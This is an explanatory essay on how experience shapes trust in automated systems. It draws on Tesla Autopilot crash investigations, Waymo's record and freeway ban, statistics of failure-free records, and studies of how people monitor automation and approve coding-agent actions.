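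On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither the driver nor the car had braked, and the car's data showed no sign that it had detected the truck.

US-27A has four lanes and a central median, but unlike on a limited-access road, vehicles can turn across it. Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, later tested the Model S on a track. The car avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes in the same tests responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. This weakness would almost never matter on the roads named in the manual, but it mattered on US-27A whenever somebody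 turned across the car's path.

The car's behaviour may have made the road seem suitable. Its software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. A driver who had noticed that Autopilot imposed tighter speed limits on other roads could easily have taken the higher limit as a sign that this road was suitable for Autopilot.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. NTSB concluded that this pattern of use showed overreliance and "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The evidence is strong for overreliance but weaker for a lack of understanding. NTSB acknowledged that the driver either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and its investigators could not establish why he was inattentive.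 A driver who knew the limits and accepted the danger would have produced the same data. This driver had eight speeding violations in about five years, which fits a high tolerance for risk at least as well as a mistaken belief about the car.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's cars could already identify the type of road from satellite positioning and map data. In September 2016 Tesla updated the software across its fleet to warn drivers sooner and to disable Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

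### The regulator's investigations

NHTSA closed its first investigation, which followed the Williston crash, without identifying a pattern of safety defects. Its next major one ended differently. NHTSA (2024) reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

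- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much the system could do, and that this had produced "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The 145 crashes on slippery roads are the clearest cases of the system operating outside its domain, because Tesla's recommendations excluded such conditions. The type of failure seen in Williston also recurred. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Model Y on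 a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer.

The crash analysis clearly shows that drivers reacted late. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of 135 crashes, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. The evidence on what drivers expected is less certain, because NHTSA worked mainly from video, vehicle data and the design of the cars, and a distracted driver with accurate beliefs about Autopilot would also brake late. NHTSA did identify the name "Autopilot" as a plausible source of false beliefs, since it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers mostly chose words such as "assist". The 467 crashes also do not give a failure rate, because gaps in Tesla's data left the number of crashes on Autopilot uncertain.

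Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility. This system also steers on city streets and still needs a driver's supervision. It is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras and alert the driver in time. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall. The case covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, and involves nine crashes, one of them fatal.

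In a letter to Tesla that July, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. That would be a different mistake from the one at Williston, where the type of road was obvious. Drivers may know that fog impairs cameras but still be unable to judge whether the fog ahead is too thick for them. They depend on the car to warn them, which it can't do if it doesn't detect the problem.

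In October, the regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened another case, a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes from federal records. The records were so heavily redacted that it was unclear what the public could learn from them.

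### Waymo's good average and its freeway ban

Waymo runs driverless taxis and decides where they may go, so its passengers do not have to know the operational design domain. The published safety record is the obvious evidence for them to use when deciding whether to ride.

Waymo's safety record is very good. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

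On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and it paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It had already paused them in May after similar incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the problem, and that the November incidents happened despite the corrections.

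The record and the ban are consistent. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. The company began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that it had allowed freeway driving in just five of its 13 operating areas. Construction closures are a small part even of freeway driving. Suppose they accounted for one in every 10,000 of Waymo's miles, and injury crashes were a hundred times as common there as elsewhere. The closures would add about two crashes to a total of roughly 180, raising the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. The real incidents would not have changed the rate at all, because a car that drives past construction workers without hitting them isn't counted as an injury crash.

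Waymo addresses the problem of unequal conditions by adjusting the human benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies do not, so according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash. However, Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage comes as an annual average. None of its cities in the comparison gets much snow, so its record does not show how safely its cars would drive in a snowy one.

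Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles, mostly because the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco, at 6.71 crashes per million miles against 2.49. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the advantage in the IIHS study did not extend to Austin, though the dataset there was small.

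Passengers can learn from Waymo's methodology that the 82% does not describe freeways, but they cannot look up how often the cars mishandle construction closures, because that would require knowing how many closures the cars met and handled properly. The ban can also mislead people into refusing a Waymo on city streets, where the record is good, because of a failure on freeways. Ullrich and colleagues trace overtrust and distrust to the same habit of generalising, with distrust arising when people see a machine fail in one situation and conclude that it is unreliable in general.

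### Systems that change under the user

In all of these cases the failure rate varied with the environment. Makers can also change the system itself, often without the user doing anything. The failure rate then depends on the version v as well, so p(e) becomes p(e, v), and experience with one version is only partial evidence about the next.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology may differ from what it was when the cars drove many of their 270 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions a newspaper analysis of federal data that found Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, which would mean that the older miles make the present cars look worse than they are.

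But an update can also leave a fault in place. Late in 2025, Waymo sent its cars a software update to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed. An update can even break something that used to work, which software engineers call a regression. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term it had found frequently in the company's internal documents.

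Car owners can usually find out which software version they have and read a summary of what changed, but they can rarely find out how the failure rate changed in the conditions they drive in. Even NHTSA had to formally ask Tesla how far Full Self-Driving can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which updates each crashed car had installed.

The provider of an AI assistant may replace the underlying model without changing the assistant's name or interface. The new model can make fewer errors and still cost the user more, as the tax assistant from the earlier sections shows. Suppose that in every 1,000 returns, a new model halves missed deductions from 20 to 10 but doubles cases of omitted income from 5 to 10. Counting the one missed credit, total errors fall from 26 to 21, so the provider can truthfully say the assistant is more accurate. But the expected loss per return rises from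 $35.10 to $55.10, because omitted income costs ten times as much as a missed deduction.

A filer may learn that the model has changed if the provider announces it or displays the model's name. The filer can partly test the new model by running past returns with known correct answers through it. A handful of returns would reveal a large change but not a rise from 5 errors in 1,000 to 10, and they would cover only situations the filer has already been in.

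AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, and their environment increasingly includes other agents. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several fields, explains that one agent's output often becomes another's input. Errors can therefore spread and grow, and people find it hard to detect them or trace where they began. The review does not measure how often this causes harm.

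Suppose the tax assistant gets its figures from another company's bookkeeping agent. The assistant leaves out income in 0.5% of returns when the accounts are in order and in 20% when they are muddled. If the bookkeeping agent muddles 1% of accounts, the assistant's overall error rate, the weighted average of the two, is about 0.7%. If an update makes the bookkeeping agent muddle 10% of accounts, the assistant's error rate rises to about 2.5%, even though the assistant and its version number haven't changed.

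This is the hardest change for a user to notice. The filer may know that the two agents are connected, but has no particular reason to follow a bookkeeping service's updates while judging a tax assistant. If the software lets the filer see the accounts before the assistant uses them, checking them would catch a mix-up that isn't visible in the finished return. With a longer chain of agents, the filer would have to repeat that check at every link and would lose much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

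## What a clean record shows and what it hides

Even if a system and its environment never change, experience can lead people to think the system is much safer than it is. A long run of uses without trouble is evidence of reliability, but people can easily overestimate how strong that evidence is. Rare failures seldom happen to any one user. People who trust a system also tend to check it less, so they miss some of the failures that do happen.

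### The chance of seeing nothing go wrong

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one use without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n uses is

P(no failure in n uses) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 0.1% of uses, about 90% of people who use it 100 times never see it fail (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). At a failure rate of 1%, ten times higher, about 37% still see no failure.

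Most of the other 10% see exactly one failure in 100 uses, which suggests a rate of 1%, ten times the true rate. If everyone estimated the rate from their own record alone, the average estimate would be correct, but nine in ten people would estimate zero and one in ten would estimate far too high. When failures are rare, personal experience therefore tends to lead many people to overtrust a system and a few to strongly undertrust it.

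The tax assistant from the earlier sections leaves out income in 0.5% of returns. Someone who files one return a year has a 95% chance of going ten years without this error, even though it accounts for $25 of the $35.10 expected loss per return.

### The rule of three

A clean record does rule out high failure rates. To find out which ones, we can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

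(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has been used n times without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean uses the bound is 3%, so the system could still fail in three uses out of 100. The approximation is poor for very short records. After ten clean uses, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

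| Clean uses | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this record if the system fails once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Few people use anything 3,000 times under the same conditions and record the results, so personal experience can almost never establish that a failure is as rare as one in 1,000.

Laplace's rule of succession is one way to get a best estimate of the failure rate rather than an upper bound. It adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of uses, then divides the first by the second. After 100 uses without a failure, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, that is about ten times the true rate. A clean record therefore doesn't have to lead to overtrust, which happens when people assume that a system that hasn't failed so far never will.

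### Choices learned from experience

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) tested how people treat rare outcomes that they have to discover for themselves. One group read the odds of two gambles and chose between them. The other group had two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

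In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of the people who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Across the problems, people who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warranted, while people who read descriptions tended to do the opposite. The latter fits the earlier survey on causes of death, in which people overestimated rare dangers that the experimenters had named.

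The typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. Someone who drew seven times from the gamble had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* that these small samples explain most of the result, so people may give a rare event fair weight once they have seen it. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, so an old failure would count for less. But small samples alone are enough to produce overtrust, because most users of a reliable system have never seen the failure.

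### Four weeks with a feeding robot

Ullrich and colleagues tracked people's trust in a machine through a long run of successes. They asked 110 people, mostly students or people with an academic background, to imagine a 28-day safari holiday while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a safari, which came with jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a car trip to another village, which came with a boring video. The car trip let them check whether the robot had fed the cat and make an emergency call if it hadn't. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

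| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average control calls per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. The cat died for 51% of participants who owned a pet in real life and 63% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants learned whether the cat had been fed only on days they took the car trip. They averaged about eight trips over the first three weeks, so the typical participant had confirmed about eight of the 21 feedings. With eight successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate is 31%. Finding the cat alive also ruled out a long run of earlier failures, but it couldn't rule out a single missed meal. Trust kept rising while participants collected less new evidence each week.

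Before the holiday, half the participants had also seen a video of the robot preparing the food properly, and half had seen it fail. Independently of this, half had read enthusiastic customer reviews and half had read disappointed ones. Average trust was initially 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one, but after one week of experience the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made a difference of only 0.6 points at the start, and this difference disappeared within a week. In the final week, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than people who had read bad ones (3.0 against 3.9), perhaps because the failure disappointed them more.

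Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed the number of calls or the number of dead cats. The cat died for 64% of the people who saw the good demonstration and 52% of those who saw the bad one. This is weak evidence that the video had no effect, because with about 55 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 30 percentage points. Personal experience clearly affected trust ratings more than other information did, but seeing a bad demonstration may still have prevented some of the deaths.

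Participants may have skipped calls that they would have made for their own pet, because the cat was imaginary and they were bored. Most said they had behaved as they would in reality, but people can't easily predict how they would behave. Ullrich and colleagues also discuss the objection that anyone would trust a machine that had worked for so long. They reply that users of real systems often have the same experience, since failures are rare and happen to only a few people.

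### Failures that count as successes

A participant who went on safari while the robot failed had no way of knowing about it that day. In many real systems, too, users notice only some of the failures. If c is the share of failures that a user notices, the chance of noticing none in n uses is

P(no noticed failure in n uses) = (1 − c·p)ⁿ

Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses and someone uses it 200 times. On average it fails twice.

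| Share of failures noticed | Chance of noticing none in 200 uses | 95% upper bound on the true failure rate after noticing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 30% |

The last column adapts the rule of three. A record with no noticed failures puts an upper bound of 3/n on c·p, so the upper bound on p is 3/(c·n). Checking less carefully makes a clean record more likely but raises this bound. Someone who never checks will always have a clean record, but it does not limit how high p could be.

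A clean record reinforces itself because it lowers perceived risk, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. For example, a tax filer who comes to expect errors to cost less than $10 on average will stop buying a $10 check. They will then notice fewer failures, which makes the record look even cleaner. The filer forgets that nobody checked those returns and counts them as successes instead of leaving them out of the record.

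The share of failures that people notice also depends on the type. If the assistant leaves out income, the tax authority may write to the filer, who learns of the failure without having checked anything, but if it misses a deduction, the filer may never find out. The filer's experience is therefore a better guide to omitted income than to missed deductions, even though missed deductions are four times as common.

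### Monitoring a machine that usually works

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how people monitor automation. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system caught about 88% of faults throughout for some participants and about 56% throughout for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

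Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose automation kept switching between more and less reliable noticed about four-fifths. The gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch for faults, and they noticed them efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

Constant reliability therefore made people monitor badly only when they also had other tasks to attend to, so part of the effect may be a reasonable way of dividing limited effort (see the later section on everyday use). The result still fits the loop, because participants noticed fewer of the machine's failures when its record was steadier. Even at its best, the automation missed one fault in eight, so participants had many more chances to learn from its failures than they would have had at a rate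 of one in 1,000.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to everyday conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The decline could reflect fatigue, growing trust, or both. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) measured trust directly in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* and found that it grew with experience, and that higher trust was associated with poorer monitoring of the most demanding display. This is better evidence of a link between trust and checking, but a correlation can't show that trust caused the poorer monitoring.

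### Approving what a coding agent does

AI coding agents write software and take actions such as running commands or installing programs. Many ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to check each request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code. A developer who reviews only the code can therefore miss a harmful action.

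Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, including the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Users' interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

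The first trend looks like complacency, but the second doesn't, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt the agent less. Experienced users may instead have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, describes the shift as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting that never suited them.

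The rise in interruptions doesn't rule out complacency, though. Users who switch off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could rise for this reason even if users were paying no more attention than before. The users with 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, and may have trusted it more from the start. Most importantly, neither trend shows what share of harmful actions users caught.

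*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people refuse a dangerous permission request. A vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

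At these rates, a clean record would mean very little. If an agent made one dangerous request in every 100, someone who caught 5% of them would have a 90% chance of catching none in 200 requests. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was making an automated check the default in place of human approval.

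Real users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the same article. This tells us little by itself, because most requests are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too. The rate at which users reject the agent's plans, 39%, is more informative. People evidently still examine some of its work closely, so they haven't come to trust it in everything. They may think plans are worth reading but find permission requests an interruption after the first few dozen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar behavior among software practitioners, who clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

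*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI-written code in real projects by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general. The typical size of the AI-written changes stayed the same, which suggests the work hadn't become easier to review.

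But reviewers might also approve more changes because they learn what an agent does well and assign it more suitable tasks. To distinguish this from declining care, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes had faults. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to complete, according to the study, because changes waited in a queue while reviewers' workload grew. Overloaded reviewers may check code less closely even if they don't trust it more.

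### Checking less with accurate beliefs

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model how perceived reliability affects checking. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort, s, to put into verifying the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance that a delegated task ends well is

p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

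where p_a is the AI's chance of success, p_w is the worker's, and φ(s) is the chance that effort s will reveal an error. In the model's main example the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Without checking, delegation lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%. It raises the rate only if the worker catches more than about 38% of the AI's errors.

In one version, the AI is still 65% accurate, but the worker thinks it is 70% accurate. This small mistake affects both decisions. The worker expects errors in 30% of tasks instead of 35%, so they expect a seventh less benefit from any given amount of checking. They also underestimate the loss from delegating without checking. In the example, the worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure, so each percentage point of success is worth 0.14 units. Unchecked delegation loses them 1.4 units through lower accuracy, but they think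 it loses only 0.7. A worker who is bad at finding errors, and who would save between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort by delegating, will therefore delegate without checking even though they would be better off doing the task themselves.

Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI widens the range of workers whose output becomes less valuable to their employer. Underestimating it, at 60%, narrows this range but causes some workers to miss gains from using the AI.

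In their main result, a worker who knows exactly how often the AI fails may still check too little from the employer's point of view, because the worker bears the effort of checking while much of the loss from an error falls on the employer. This matters for the evidence on coding agents, because a developer who approves everything may know the risk and expect someone else to bear the loss.

The model is theoretical, and Huang and colleagues chose the numbers in the main example to illustrate it. They also show how to fit it to data from a clinician who read chest X-rays, and estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The AI alone got 14 of the 38 cases right, and the clinician got 15 right with its help, so the estimate rests on a difference of one case and is useful only as a demonstration of the method.

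### Agreement as a false check

People often check an AI by comparing its answer with their own. If the two agree, both look more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on whether they rest on separate evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study the effects of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's recommendation as independent of one's own information when the two overlap. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Bennouna compares the effect to an echo chamber, where hearing their own view repeated makes people more confident in it without giving them new evidence.

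Suppose a person starts with even odds on an answer, then finds evidence that makes it 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. An equally capable AI reaches the same answer with the same confidence. If their evidence is entirely separate, the odds multiply to 16 to 1 and the answer is 94% likely. If they have the same evidence, the answer is still 80% likely. If half of the evidence is shared, it is about 86% likely. A person who ignores the overlap will believe 94% in all three cases.

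Correlation neglect makes the checking loop worse, because comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the person and the AI both make. For example, a tax filer might wrongly think that a certain payment is tax-free and use an AI assistant that makes the same common error. The filer checks the return, sees that it matches their own view, and counts another success.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a model that can be compared with data. It shows that people who trust the AI fully and ignore the overlap between its evidence and their own can become less accurate with its help if they already know more than half of its evidence. At 90% overlap, this happens whenever the AI's evidence is less than 80% as informative as the person's own. Trusting the AI less then protects people by limiting how much they double-count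 the shared evidence.

The researchers tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an AI's response, and answered again. AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. From the data, the researchers could rule out complete correlation neglect, but they couldn't determine how much of the overlap people noticed. The overlap was small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker AI model.

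People strongly undertrusted the AI, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, compared with 85% for people using it. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it in 70% of cases. A simulated rule that weighed both sides properly followed it in 92% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than people did, probably because people could read the weaker model's reasoning and spot when it was bad.

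These results count against the idea that agreement with an AI usually makes people too confident. In the example with equally capable partners, a person who ignores the overlap in evidence and gives the AI a quarter of full weight will be too confident only if the overlap is more than 60%. The overlap in ChatBench was far below that. It could be much higher in other work, such as when a doctor and an AI look at the same scan.

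In an interview with MIT IDE, the researcher Alex Moehring described such a case, an experiment with people reading chest X-rays. The readers treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. They also gave the AI too little weight, as in ChatBench. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate. Correlation neglect and undertrust can therefore occur together, and whether people end up overconfident depends on how much information the two sources share. Neither study followed people through months of apparently successful use, when a clean record might lead them to give the AI more weight.

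### Whether some miscalibration is necessary

In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, Collins and Juvina (2021) argue that some temporary overtrust is useful, because matching trust to the evidence at all times would stop people from learning. Someone has to rely on a new partner before that partner can prove reliable, and a partner who failed once may deserve another chance. For example, two players stuck in a cycle of betrayal can begin to cooperate only if one takes a chance on the other without good evidence.

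Their experiment used an investment game of 120 rounds. In each round, participants had 40 points to keep or divide among three partners, whom the researchers described as other people or as computer programs. All three were programs. A partner who took part received four times the points sent and returned some of them. One partner took part in every round, another in about every third round and the last in about every sixth. For the first 70 rounds, each partner returned 75% of what it received, so participants got back three times what they had sent. After that, the partners returned only 25% on average, so participants got back what they had sent.

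During the generous phase, participants sent more and more points to the partner who was always available and fewer to the other two, even though all three returned the same share. When the returns fell, participants sharply cut what they sent to the favoured partner and briefly sent more to the others. Collins and Juvina interpret this increase as an attempt to build trust with the partners participants had neglected.

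The evidence for the attempt is thin. The researchers recruited 44 people and excluded 11 because their choices looked erratic or hard to interpret. They acknowledge in a footnote that the increase was too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect. The experiment also measured trust by the number of points participants sent, which doesn't show what they believed. Someone might send five points to a partner they consider unreliable just to test that judgment.

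That possibility weakens the objection, because a person can take a risk to learn something without underestimating the risk. In Wagner and colleagues' framework, they can estimate the expected loss correctly and accept it because the information is worth having. Part of the argument also applies better to people than to machines, since a person may become more trustworthy when someone trusts them, but a tax assistant won't usually make fewer mistakes because a filer relies on it.

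Collins and Juvina are right that people who refuse to rely on anything unproven will never collect the evidence that could change their minds. But people can collect that evidence without overtrusting if they check the results. An accounting firm that knows nothing about a new tax assistant could use it for 300 returns and check every one thoroughly. If the firm found no errors, it could conclude that the assistant probably fails in less than 1% of similar returns, without ever having assumed that the assistant was safe.

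## The belief that a system does not make mistakes

Some people never test a new system because they assume from the start that it works. Everyday technology gives them some reason to assume this. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly every time, and if its answer looks wrong, someone has almost certainly pressed the wrong key. Aerospace engineers work to a similar standard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) puts the required rate of catastrophic faults in civil aircraft electronics at around one in a billion. People who expect the same reliability from a chatbot or a new accounting program are using a failure rate that is right for a different kind of machine.

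Hobbs and Li write that people assume by default that automation is perfect, which leads them to overtrust it at first, and that any mistake quickly erodes this trust.

### High expectations and all-or-nothing thinking

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, used the term "perfect automation schema" for the expectation that a machine will not make mistakes. In three experiments, nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from a machine or another person. The students rated the automated aid more highly than the human one, but they were more likely to reject the machine's help when they should have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that a machine's errors stand out because people expect it to be nearly perfect, while they expect a person to make occasional mistakes.

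How much one error damages trust depends on how people think a system can fail, as well as on how high their expectations are. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to use the tax assistant from the earlier sections. Ann thinks software either works, in which case it makes one error in 1,000 returns, or is broken, in which case it gets half of them wrong. She puts the chance that it is broken at 1%. Ben also thinks there is a 99% chance that it works, but he allows a 0.9% chance that it is mediocre and gets 5% of returns wrong, and only a 0.1% chance that it is broken. Before the first return, Ann expects an error rate of 0.6% and Ben expects 0.2%. If the assistant gets that return wrong, Bayes' rule implies that Ann should now expect errors in 42% of future returns, and Ben in 14%. Ann loses more trust, even though Ben had higher expectations, because she has no category for useful software that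 sometimes makes mistakes.

In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) turned the schema into a questionnaire with two scales. One measures high expectations, such as the belief that automated systems rarely make mistakes. The other measures all-or-nothing thinking, such as the belief that a system that makes an error is broken. In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. All-or-nothing thinking predicted a larger drop in trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not. The scales were only weakly related, so Merritt and colleagues suggested treating them as separate traits, with all-or-nothing thinking as the better measure of the schema.

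High expectations therefore matter most before anyone notices an error, when they keep perceived risk low. Once someone notices one, all-or-nothing thinking can turn overtrust into undertrust. However, the questionnaire asks about automated systems in general, and someone may be stricter about autopilots than about chatbots.

The swing to undertrust can also be dangerous. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, and Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots. They also cite a study in which a pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off if it made one mistake.

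### A court that presumes the computer is right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A person can stop believing that a machine is perfect after one error, but this legal rule stays in force until someone changes it. It contributed to the Post Office scandal, one of the largest miscarriages of justice in British history.

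In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. If Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the postmaster responsible. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. At a branch in Dalmellington, for example, the screen froze during an £8,000 cash transfer and the postmaster pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer several times, leaving a false discrepancy of £24,000. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

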